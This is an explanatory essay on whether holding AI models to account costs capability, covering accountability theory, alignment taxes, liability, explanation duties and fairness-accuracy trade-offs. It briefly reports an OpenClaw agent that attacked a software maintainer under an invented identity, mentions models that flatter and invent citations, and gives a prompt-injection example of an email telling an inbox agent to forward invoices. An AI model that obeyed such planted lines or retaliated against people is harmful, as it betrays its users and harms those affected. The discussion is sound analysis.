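# Does holding AI models to account reduce what they can do?

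## Accountability, normative distinctions and capability: the claim stated

Large language models are AI systems that write text and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Doctors use them to summarise clinical notes, bankers use them to draft credit memos, and civil servants use them to prepare policy papers. When a wrong output does harm, somebody ought to answer for it. Many people therefore want models to observe normative distinctions, such as those between what is permitted and what is forbidden, or between what is known and what is guessed. A common objection is that enforcing these distinctions makes a model less capable, so accountable AI has to be weaker AI. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, because writers on AI use "accountability" in several senses and use "capability" to mean both what a model could do and what its users receive.

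### Who answers, to whom and for what

Most research on the subject starts from a 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an employer or the public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, makes explicit that the forum also needs a standard to judge by. This may be a contract when an employee answers to an employer, or local ordinances and ordinary decency when a noisy neighbour answers to other residents. An actor can also be more accountable to one forum than to another. The World Bank, in one of Lechterman's examples, is very accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly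 at all to the people its decisions affect.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses clause 61 of Magna Carta as an illustration, and the clause contains the whole accountability relation. The barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number to watch over the king's promises. Four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to him and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

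Answerability is the part of the accountability relation that requires someone to explain what they did and why. It is easy to confuse with blame, compensation and sanctions, which may follow it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan on a model's advice, and the advice turns out to rest on a data error. The bank is answerable if it has to explain to the applicant how it came to refuse the loan. Blame is a judgment that a particular person was at fault, such as a credit officer who ignored a warning, and it depends on what that person knew and could have done. Compensation is money for the applicant's loss, which the bank may owe even if nobody was at fault. A sanction is a penalty, such as a regulator's fine, and the applicant may receive none of it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey how several disciplines use these terms, and they list two more remedies,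 correcting the error and guaranteeing that it will not recur. They also report a usage in which accountability is "soft" if a forum can only demand answers and "hard" if it can also punish or compensate. Kun would not count the soft kind as accountability, and Bovens's mention of consequences suggests the same view.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, distinguishes several parties involved with an AI model: the provider who supplies it, the integrator who builds a product on it, the deployer who puts the product into use, and the people who oversee its use. The standard view, stated as a principle in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), is that accountability stays with humans and must not shift to the AI. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because nobody can sue a model, punish it or make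 it feel remorse.

Some authors would nonetheless place legal liability on AI systems directly. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose position Lechterman discusses, hold that software can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Cranefield and Oren want software agents to give and demand accounts. In their imagined earthquake scenario, a human operator asks a delivery robot why it arrived late, learns that a rule kept it from requesting a new aerial map, and changes the rule. The example doesn't depend on the robot deserving blame. *Follow the Norm*, by Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), takes a middle position. It treats the model as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons auditors can examine, without claiming that the model is a moral agent.

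On the standard view, a developer, deployer or user answers for a model's conduct roughly as an owner answers for a pet. This works well enough in most cases, but it fails when nobody can find the person or company responsible. *No One to Blame* describes an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw that attacked a software project's maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

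### Normative distinctions

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes norms as shared rules that classify conduct as "OK" or "not OK", which a community enforces by sanctioning or excluding those who break them. A normative distinction is a difference that affects what one may do, say or rely on. Almost any difference can become normative if a group enforces it, including arbitrary differences in dress or greeting. Four kinds of normative distinction come up constantly with AI models.

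- A user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The distinction is between permitted and forbidden requests.
- A lawyer asks for precedents, and the model supplies an invented case in the same tone as the real ones. Here the line runs between what the model has grounds for and what it has guessed.
- A model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's short credit history. If nobody can establish whether the credit history played any part in the recommendation, the applicant has a reason but no way to contest it. What matters is whether other people can check the reason.
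- An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps with software tools, is sorting an inbox. One email contains a line telling it to forward all invoices to an outside address. The sender has no authority over the agent, and the agent has to treat the line as text to read, not as an order.

A constraint is anything in the training, design or deployment of a model that makes it observe a distinction of this sort. Training a model to refuse is a constraint, and so is a permission system that stops an agent from sending email. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues point out that observing a norm and avoiding harm vary independently: a system that keeps strictly to honesty may expose a friend's secret, and one that breaks a norm of loyalty to its user may do good by reporting fraud.

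### Training, capability and delivered capability

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The network learns grammar, facts, programming and much else in the process. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks.

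Post-training is all the training after that. It shapes how the model behaves, such as whether it follows instructions, what it refuses and how it expresses uncertainty. Developers usually begin by training the model on good answers that people have written.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a widely used post-training method. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that the method relies on people recognising a good answer and on the reward model representing their preferences faithfully.

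Dung and Mai also observe that a model usually learns most of its capabilities in pretraining, and that the later stages mainly draw them out. The division is rough, because developers also use post-training to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Still, it suggests that a constraint might either damage an ability the model has or leave the ability intact but keep users from reaching it.

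Capability is what a model can do without restrictions, as measured on tasks. Delivered capability is what a user gets once safeguards are in place. Suppose a company adds a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that flags requests or outputs for blocking, and the classifier stops one chemistry question in ten. The model's capability in chemistry hasn't changed, but its delivered capability has fallen because a chemist who pays for it gets fewer answers.

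Jan Leike, who then led safety work at OpenAI, describes an early commercial case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that made some legitimate uses harder. Two competing products with fewer safeguards became more widely used, but Leike warns that this is only a correlation because the products also differed in other ways.

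Post-training can also make a model more useful without increasing its raw ability. Leike reports that people significantly preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions, to answers from the base model GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. A test of raw ability would not have measured this gain, and for the same reason it can fail to measure the usefulness that a safeguard removes.

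### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time that someone loses by making a model safe or well behaved. Many papers call the loss of performance the "safety tax".

The idea predates its name and was first about development time. In *aligning adds time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) compared two imaginary projects to build a very advanced AI with the same ideas and computers. One hurries but takes enough care to have a better than 25% chance of success, and the other cuts every corner. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less. He drew analogies from engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

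Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea and spoke of the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). Within a few years, researchers were applying the term to language models, where the tax could be measured, rather than to hypothetical projects. Amanda Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes", and Long Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a tax gives people an incentive to use unaligned models.

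Leike's 2022 post separates three costs that the single word had covered.

An aligned model has a **performance tax** on a capability if it scores lower than an unaligned baseline, whose score is Z. Leike suggests measuring the tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs, while answering, to get back to Z. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation and the tax is 100%. Leike also gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. The correct figure is 30%, as noted in *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, because the total is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 times the original computation.

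A **development tax** is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computation, and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and he thought most of that expense would not grow with the size of the model.

A **time-to-deployment tax** is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. This delay was about nine months for GPT-3. By 2022 OpenAI could do the work within three months because it could reuse data and code. These figures are four years old and describe models far weaker than today's, but the categories are still used.

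The claim that accountability lowers capability concerns the performance tax. The other two taxes matter to it because a developer can often reduce one tax by accepting more of another. For example, OpenAI saw InstructGPT's scores fall on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, and did extra work to recover most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the later training.

How large a performance tax looks also depends on how one defines it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training and subtracts the score afterwards:

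tax = score(before) − score(after)

That is simple to compute, but it doesn't measure how much safety the training achieved. A method that barely changes the model's behaviour will tend to show a small tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target, so that two methods can be compared. This stricter definition requires more work from the experimenter, who has to specify the safety test and an acceptable rate of violations.

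### The argument

In these terms the claim becomes an argument with three premises.

1. Holding someone to account for a model's conduct requires that a forum can assess the conduct against norms.
2. A forum can assess the conduct only if a constraint makes the model observe the distinctions those norms draw.
3. Such a constraint lowers what the model can do.

Therefore, accountability requires giving up some capability.

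Premise 1 is the least contested. Lechterman concludes that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with norms that people have already settled, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify the compliance of conduct to which no norm can be applied. But because the norms must be settled first, a developer cannot use accountability to decide which requests a model ought to refuse.

Premise 2 is more doubtful. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that "answerability presupposes detectability", meaning that an organisation cannot explain or correct an output it cannot recognise as wrong. That is plausible, but weaker than the premise. Police can assess a motorist's speed when nothing in the car holds it to the limit, and a law can make a company pay for harm without constraining its model. The premise does describe the direction developers have taken. *Follow the Norm* reports a shift from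 mechanisms that act after the event towards building norms into the model.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, partly because "some capability" may mean a trace or a great deal. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from "No Tax", where aligning a system loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. Dung and Mai give an example near the "Max Tax" end. They say that building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be safe, but would sacrifice so many benefits that many developers would refuse. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that "No Tax" is not the best case, since a constraint might improve performance. The conclusion would be true whether a model lost one point on a benchmark or a whole field of work, but the two losses would call for quite different decisions.

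The premise may also hold only for some constraints. In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, a small language model joined two stronger ones to debate difficult exam questions. The stronger models shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" in place of "because". Newcomers that followed the rule more reliably answered more questions correctly because they got access to better reasoning. Newcomers that had a memory of past debates but no component for working out the rule stayed below 30% accuracy. The experimenters built the reward into the setting, so the result is weak evidence of how often following norms improves performance, but it shows that premise 3 is false as a statement about every constraint. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, also finds that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together,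 not assuming that safety reduces usefulness.

The conclusion could still hold. If accountability in some setting needs four constraints and one of them reduces what a model can do, then accountability there reduces it too, unless the other three make up for the loss. But the size of the loss then depends on which distinctions the setting calls for. For example, a model that refuses a forbidden request withholds an answer by design, but a model can mark a guess as a guess and still give it.

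## Whether accountability needs a constraint on the model

A general legal duty on AI systems to explain their decisions could leave people with worse systems. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, illustrate this with a smart toaster. A manufacturer that had to make the toaster explain why it stopped toasting when it did might remove the smart feature, either to avoid the engineering work or for fear of lawsuits. They don't object to explanation itself, though, and would accept a slightly less accurate system for approving loans if people could then verify that it doesn't discriminate.

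"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" sets out three conditions under which an explanation is worth requiring. First, the decision has to affect someone other than the person who makes it. An investor who loses a client's money may owe the client an explanation, but an investor who loses only their own money does not. Second, somebody has to be able to act on the explanation, for example by awarding damages or preventing a repetition. Third, there has to be some reason to suspect an error, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. These conditions are matters of degree, so less suspicion is needed when an injury is serious and a court can redress it.

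Much of a duty to explain can be met without placing demands on the model itself. The duty therefore gives less support than it seems to for premise 2, the claim that a forum can assess conduct only if a constraint makes the model observe the relevant norms. For Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation has to let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an auditor can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. More formally, suppose the system gives the prediction ŷ for an input x, and a separate explanation system offers a simple rule that gives the prediction ỹ. The explanation is faithful near x if ỹ = ŷ and the two still agree when x changes slightly. An auditor can check this without looking inside the model. A regulator could also require agreement in only some proportion of cases, so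 that the system can use more complex logic where necessary.

Someone has to plan for this, because a system cannot be run again on inputs that have been deleted. A doctor who is sued, by contrast, can usually reconstruct the reasons for a diagnosis. The method works best when the inputs are separate items on a form. The group's example of a hard case is a security system that scans faces, where testing for gender bias requires a second face identical to the first except for gender. An auditor testing a language model on thirty pages of clinical notes has a similar difficulty.

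### Accountability that leaves the model alone

Some forms of accountability don't need an explanation at all. Under strict liability, whoever causes an injury owes damages whether or not they did anything wrong, so their reasons are irrelevant. As Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe, American law lets a person injured by a badly designed product recover damages without asking how the manufacturer arrived at the design. A manufacturer can insure against such claims, and an insurer with enough past claims to go on can set a premium without knowing how the product works. (For a model released last month there may be hardly any past claims.)

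Blame and the duty to compensate do not always fall on the same party, as in the case of the refused loan. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that deciding who is to blame and deciding who must compensate the victim require different information, and that neither answer entails the other. A court that applies strict liability has to know that the product caused the injury. To blame an engineer, it would also have to know what the engineer had tested and could have foreseen. If the model's workings are opaque, that may excuse the engineer, or it may have made releasing the model reckless.

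Records can supply much of the information needed to assign blame. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) uses the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who built or used a system didn't mean to hide anything but never thought to record what they did. The remedy is to keep logs that an auditor can read later. A lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of an algorithm called nH Predict concerns patients who lost coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors considered necessary. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a federal court in March 2026 ordered the company to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of its internal AI review board. The company could comply without altering the algorithm.

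In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants the public to scrutinize such human choices. She considers a child-protection algorithm that tells parents what to change to keep their child. This is a kind of explanation, but the parents cannot question it and have little choice except to obey, so it gives the state more power over them. She wants officials to justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that people have set through politics.

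In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) argues that effective regulation need not trade safety against innovation. He recommends starting with procedural duties, such as documenting a system's performance and the developer's efforts to improve it. These cost little to comply with and help both regulators and victims use existing law. Substantive duties, which set requirements for the system itself, more directly restrict the kinds of AI that anyone can build, so he would keep them few and narrow. He thereby concedes that some duties do limit what developers can build, and that regulation avoids the trade-off only where documentation is enough.

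Strict liability is often not enough for the victim, because it removes the need to prove fault but someone still has to prove that the system caused the harm. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) predicts that opacity will remain one of the most serious obstacles to this, whether the victim has to show a fault or a defect. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), when nobody can trace responsibility, people come to see the harm as an accident and the victims bear the cost of the "bad luck". The same paper treats liability and accountability as related but not identical, so a company can pay for a harm without being answerable for it.

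Liability can also lead a company to constrain its model when no law requires it. A company that expects to pay for its model's errors has a reason to prevent them, and it will probably choose the cheapest constraint. So premise 2 is false as a statement of what accountability requires, though it may often be a fair prediction of what companies will do.

### Accuracy in place of reasons

In medicine, another reason not to constrain the model is that demanding explanations may harm patients. The philosopher Alex London argued this in 2019, and Buijsman (2026) sets out his argument in *Accuracy is not all you need!* before disputing it. Doctors are themselves imperfect at explaining their decisions, and medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because people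 can follow its reasoning, some patients' diseases will go undetected and other patients will have tests they didn't need. London therefore thinks it is a mistake to put explanation ahead of accuracy where little is known about the underlying causes.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, agree that choosing an interpretable system may mean choosing a less accurate one. They want lawmakers to face this choice openly, and they call explainable AI "fool's gold".

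Buijsman objects that an accurate model may not improve the decision a patient receives, which usually comes from a person who has seen the model's output. In one experiment he reports, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, and those with advice from a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time. When people with advice disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. People can also rely on a system too much. Among 181 professional recruiters, those who had help from an 85% accurate system did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

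These results count against using a model's accuracy as the only test. They support explanations less strongly, because in most of the experiments Buijsman cites, standard explanation techniques improved people's decisions little or not at all. Explanations designed for the particular task did better in a few studies. He also notes that researchers have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so explainability may sacrifice less accuracy than London fears. Buijsman proposes that a person must be able to explain the decision but need not explain the model, which would rule out systems that leave people only checking outputs. But he grants that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

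London's view does involve a kind of limit. Accuracy tests hold only for the task tested, so a hospital that relies on them has to keep the model to that task. This constraint on deployment reduces what the model can do in practice.

### Norms as limits that nothing can outweigh

All of these arrangements treat the model as a product whose behaviour other people manage. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that governing a system by norms requires much more, and that no model trained by RLHF can meet the requirement.

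Sarma distinguishes norms from rules. A rule forbids a particular output, and an engineer can program it. A norm, such as not making assertions without evidence, applies in situations that nobody foresaw, so no finite list of rules can replace it. A system has to meet two conditions for a norm to govern it.

The first condition is incommensurability, which means that some boundaries must be categorical limits, so that no amount of anything else could compensate for crossing them. The second condition is what Sarma calls apophatic responsiveness: when a boundary is under threat, an alarm must halt the process, even if continuing has the highest expected value. The alarm can't be another calculation, because it would then depend on the same faculties it was meant to check and would need its own monitor, which would need another, and so on without end.

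Sarma argues that RLHF conflicts with both conditions. The reward model combines qualities such as accuracy, politeness and safety into one number, so if accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. A system that always produces the highest-scoring output also never stops on the grounds that continuing is impermissible; it only moves to the next best option. Sarma concludes that flattery and invented citations are permanent features of such systems, and that more training can suppress them in one field but not remove them.

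Putting everything on a single scale doesn't by itself mean that a system will give up any boundary for a large enough gain elsewhere. Let the reward be 100a + s, where a is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 otherwise, and s is the score for satisfaction. The system gives up accuracy only if doing so raises s by more than 100. If s can only range from 0 to 50, this never happens, and the system treats accuracy as a fixed limit. Real reward models don't guarantee that satisfaction is capped in this way, and users do find prompts that get models to break their rules. Sarma rejects even an infinite penalty, because the system would still be maximising. That objection is about how the system arrives at its conduct, which a forum that judges conduct may not need to know.

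A more serious difficulty is the claim that a trained model has nothing beyond maximisation. Sarma calls this "constitutive optimization", meaning that maximising an objective determines every internal step and no "architectural remainder" stands outside the loop. Developers maximise a score during training, but the finished model ordinarily doesn't use the reward model when it answers a user. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. The fact that training raised a score doesn't settle how the network arrives at those probabilities, which is a question for research.

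Sarma accepts a similar point about people. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but on Sarma's account it produced creatures whose mental mechanisms work by their own rules and do not calculate fitness. One of those mechanisms lets a person override an urge. If a process that maximises one quantity could produce a categorical stop in humans, we need a reason to think training couldn't produce one in a network, and saying that a network does nothing but maximise assumes the conclusion.

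The evidence from failures also gives Sarma's claim little support. Sarma counts a doctor who flatters a patient as failing to use a capacity, but counts a model that flatters a user as proof that the capacity is missing. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the alarm is absent but never that it is present, which makes the claim hard to test fairly. The autopilot example is doubtful too. Sarma describes an autopilot that carries on smoothly when its instruments contradict one another, while a human pilot would stop. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. The disconnection did what the alarm is supposed to do, even if, as Sarma could reply, engineers had imposed it from outside.

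Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would not establish premise 2. Sarma reaches the standard view that people remain accountable, and divides the responsibility among them: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for where they use it, and operators for verifying what it produces. Someone with the expertise and time to reject an output then has to check every consequential one. That could be expensive and would reduce the benefit of a fast model, but the requirement applies to hospitals and law firms, not to the model.

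### Conformity and commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, is more hopeful that an AI system could itself be accountable, but he doubts that making it obey would achieve this. Conformity to a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsibility, since we hold people accountable when they have broken a norm, and a system may comply by accident or through an unrelated habit. Responsibility depends instead on whether the system is committed to the norm. There are therefore four cases, depending on whether a system has that commitment and whether it conforms.

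| | Complies with the norm | Violates the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Has a commitment to it | A moral agent who deserves praise | An agent who is accountable and, on the face of it, to blame |
| Has no commitment to it | Mere conformance, which earns no praise | An incompetent system that is not accountable |

Most methods for making models behave are meant to move them from the right-hand column to the left-hand one. On Fleig-Goldstein's view, the models still stay in the bottom row.

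Since nobody can yet reliably read beliefs or intentions from inside a model, Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test of behaviour. He argues that a system has a commitment to a goal if and only if it has the capacity for meta-reflection with respect to that goal. Meta-reflection is the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow, by switching strategies when limits on memory, time, energy or anything else that holds performance back change. A chess program with a method suited to looking five moves ahead lacks this capacity if it sticks to that method once it can look fifty moves ahead.

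Commitments can differ in strength. One vegan eats meat when very hungry or to avoid seeming rude, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would die rather than eat it. One system is more strongly committed than another if the conditions under which it breaks its commitment are a proper subset of those under which the other does. This definition ranks only some pairs. For example, it does not rank a vegan who gives in only to hunger against one who gives in only to embarrassment.

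If this is correct, an accountable model would have to be more capable in at least one respect, because it would need to find new ways to keep to a norm when its circumstances got harder. But the test may be too easy. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with the capacity to win at chess has a normative commitment to winning. Many chess programs already search differently when their clock runs low, so they would seem to have a weak commitment of this kind. Fleig-Goldstein also agrees that a committed agent must be ready to accept criticism, and the way a chess program manages its clock shows no sign of that.

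Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no test of behaviour could settle whether a model is accountable, because being accountable means holding a position among people who can challenge one another, impose sanctions and withdraw trust. A model produces sentences that people then assess, but it makes no commitments and suffers no consequences. Greater capability makes the effects of a model's output more serious but doesn't change this. Fenoglio leaves open whether some future institution could give an artificial system such a position. Until one does, safeguards on a model are ways for people to meet their own obligations, and the reason to add one is that it helps someone answer for the result.

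### One overdose under three regimes

Suppose a hospital's model reads the notes of a woman with rheumatoid arthritis and recommends 15 mg of methotrexate every day. Arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and daily doses can destroy the bone marrow. A junior doctor signs the prescription and the patient dies.

Where the developer is strictly liable, her family has to show that the drug killed her and that the recommendation led to the prescription. They need blood tests and a record of what the model recommended. The law places no requirements on the model itself, so the developer decides whether to change it. If a death costs $2 million in damages and the model makes one fatal error in every 100,000 recommendations, the expected damages are $20 per recommendation. A developer who cares only about money will add a safeguard that prevents these errors if it costs less than $20 per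 recommendation, including any lost business, and will otherwise pay the damages.

A duty to give reasons requires more preparation, because the hospital must have kept the notes and the exact version of the model, and be able to rerun it under the same settings. An investigator could then change the diagnosis to choriocarcinoma, a cancer for which doctors do prescribe short daily courses of methotrexate. If the recommendation stays the same, it probably didn't depend on what the drug was for. That would help establish whether the developer should have caught the error in testing and whether the doctor should have noticed it. The duty could save the next patient, but it would have saved this one only if the doctor had seen a reason before signing and had read it critically. The recruiters in Buijsman's example suggest that people who trust a system may not read its reasons critically.

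With a prior prohibition, the prescribing software rejects daily methotrexate unless the patient's record shows an approved cancer treatment. Something has to distinguish permitted prescriptions from forbidden ones before anyone is hurt, as in premise 2, but it need not be the model. A few lines of ordinary software can do this without changing the model's knowledge of pharmacology. Delivered capability falls slightly when a cancer specialist has to telephone the pharmacy because a patient's record is incomplete.

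However, the prohibition covers only the mistake that someone thought to list. A tenfold overdose of a different drug would go through, so Sarma's point about finite lists applies here. To guard against dangerous doses in general, the hospital would need a model that can detect them in cases nobody has listed. That probably means training the model itself, which may affect its other abilities.

### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

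Damages and explanations both come after the patient's death. Money can support her family but cannot compensate her, so liability can benefit her only by prompting more care beforehand. This works tolerably well when errors are fairly common and the developer can afford to pay for each one.

Liability works badly when one error could cost more than the developer owns. Let p be the chance of the harm in a given year, H its cost and A the developer's assets. Society's expected loss is p × H, but if A is smaller than H, the developer expects to pay only p × A, because it can't pay more than it owns, however large the fine. Take a developer with $50 million and a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, and the developer's expected payment is $50,000. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would be worth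 having, but it would cost the developer twenty times what it saved in expected payments.

Compulsory insurance narrows the gap up to the limit of the policy. An insurer may also refuse cover unless the company restricts the model, in which case the insurance contract imposes the constraint. But insurers need some basis for setting a price, and there are no past claims for an event that has never happened. The statistical alternative to explanation has the same weakness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend it for problems where we can tolerate some bad outcomes while we measure them, and nobody would want to do that when the outcome is a model helping someone to release a nerve agent.

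So a narrower version of premise 2 holds. Where harm is irreversible or too large for anyone to compensate, holding people to account afterwards protects too little, and something has to prevent the conduct. A forum can still hold a company to account before it releases a model, by asking it to show what limits it has put in place. Those limits might be in the model's training, in a filter around it or in the choice of who may use it, and some may restrict a chemist with a legitimate question much more than others.

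## Why a constraint can lower performance, and when it does not

Premise 3, the claim that a constraint lowers what a model can do, has a short mathematical argument behind it. A diner with the whole menu can still order a vegetarian dish, so a rule that allows only vegetarian dishes can't improve on the diner's best choice. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, sets this out for models that make predictions. Let H be the set of all models a developer could train, K the part of it that satisfies some constraint, and L(h) the error of a model h. Then

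min L(h) for h in K ≥ min L(h) for h in H.

A constraint can't reduce the lowest error a model can reach, but it can leave it unchanged. Many different models often come within a small margin ε of the lowest error possible without the constraint. If the constraint allows even one of them, it raises the lowest error by at most ε. Fazelpour therefore thinks it's a mistake to assume in advance that a constraint will lower performance much, or at all.

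The shadow price of a limit, which mathematicians call its multiplier, measures what the limit costs at the margin. Let V(b) be the best performance possible under a limit b, where a higher b means a looser limit. The shadow price is

λ = dV/db,

or the performance gained, per unit, by loosening the limit slightly. A device that holds a lorry to 90 km/h costs the driver time on an empty motorway. In city traffic that moves at 30 km/h its shadow price is zero, because the driver would go no faster without it. Economists say that such a limit does not bind. (For someone who regards a boundary as categorical, as Sarma does, the shadow price is no reason to move it.)

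### A lending example

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to base decisions on traits such as race or sex. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) says the law is commonly interpreted as also forbidding lenders to use separate models for different groups.

In this invented example, a bank has 1,000 applicants from two groups and knows only whether each has a long or a short credit history. It earns $100 when a borrower repays and loses $400 when one defaults, so a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above 80%.

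| Applicants | Number | Chance of repaying | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, long history | 250 | 95% | $75 |
| Group A, short history | 250 | 70% | −$50 |
| Group B, long history | 250 | 90% | $50 |
| Group B, short history | 250 | 85% | $25 |

A bank that may use group membership lends to everyone except the members of group A with short histories, and expects to earn $37,500. If the bank may not use group membership, it has to treat all applicants with short histories alike. On average they repay 77.5% of the time, so the bank refuses them all and expects to earn $31,250. The ban costs the bank $6,250 and leaves 250 members of group B without loans, although they were good risks.

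Now suppose that members of group B with short histories repay only 75% of the time. Group membership still helps predict repayment, since 75% is higher than 70%. But the bank would refuse both groups of applicants anyway. The ban therefore costs it nothing, because information is worth something to the bank only if it changes a decision.

A different rule might limit the gap between the two groups' approval rates to b percentage points. With the original numbers, a bank that knows the groups approves 50% of group A and all of group B. The cheapest way to narrow this gap by one point is to refuse five members of group B with short histories, which loses 5 × $25 = $125. The shadow price is thus $125 per point for any b below 50, and zero above that. Full equality costs 50 × $125 = $6,250, the same as the ban. The bank would reach it only by refusing members of group B, so nobody in group A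 would be better off.

### Fairness and accuracy in practice

Researchers have argued for years about how much such constraints lower performance in practice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimates the loss for American courts deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. If p is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented, then detaining the defendant has a net benefit of p − c. The best rule therefore applies a single threshold, detaining everyone whose p is at least c. If the court must instead detain the same proportion of each race, the best it can do is detain the riskiest defendants of each race, which usually requires a different threshold for each. The court then releases some people who are riskier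 than some of those it detains.

The group applied this to 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, and assumed that the court would detain 30% of them. A single threshold would detain 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white ones. Three kinds of equality between the races had these estimated effects:

| What must be equal | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Rise in violent crime by released defendants |
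|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Detention rates among defendants who would not have committed a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

In the same data, banning race as an input would not have lowered performance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of their risk model and found that adding it did not improve the predictions. Requiring equal detention rates, however, lowered performance substantially. The two rules also conflict, because equalizing detention rates by setting a separate threshold for each race requires the court to use race.

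In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases of programmes that offer help and found almost no loss of accuracy from making the models fairer. A county in Kansas wanted to choose 500 people for mental-health outreach before they ended up back in jail. San Jose, in California, had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, from about 300,000. The fourth case used public data on teachers' requests for donations.

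In each case the researchers compared recall, the share of people needing help whom the model selected. Before any correction, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others, and the largest gap, in El Salvador, was 250%. The researchers then used past data to set a separate cut-off for each group that would equalise recall, and tested the cut-offs on later data. Precision, the share of those selected who needed help, never changed by more than one percentage point, which is five people on a list of 500.

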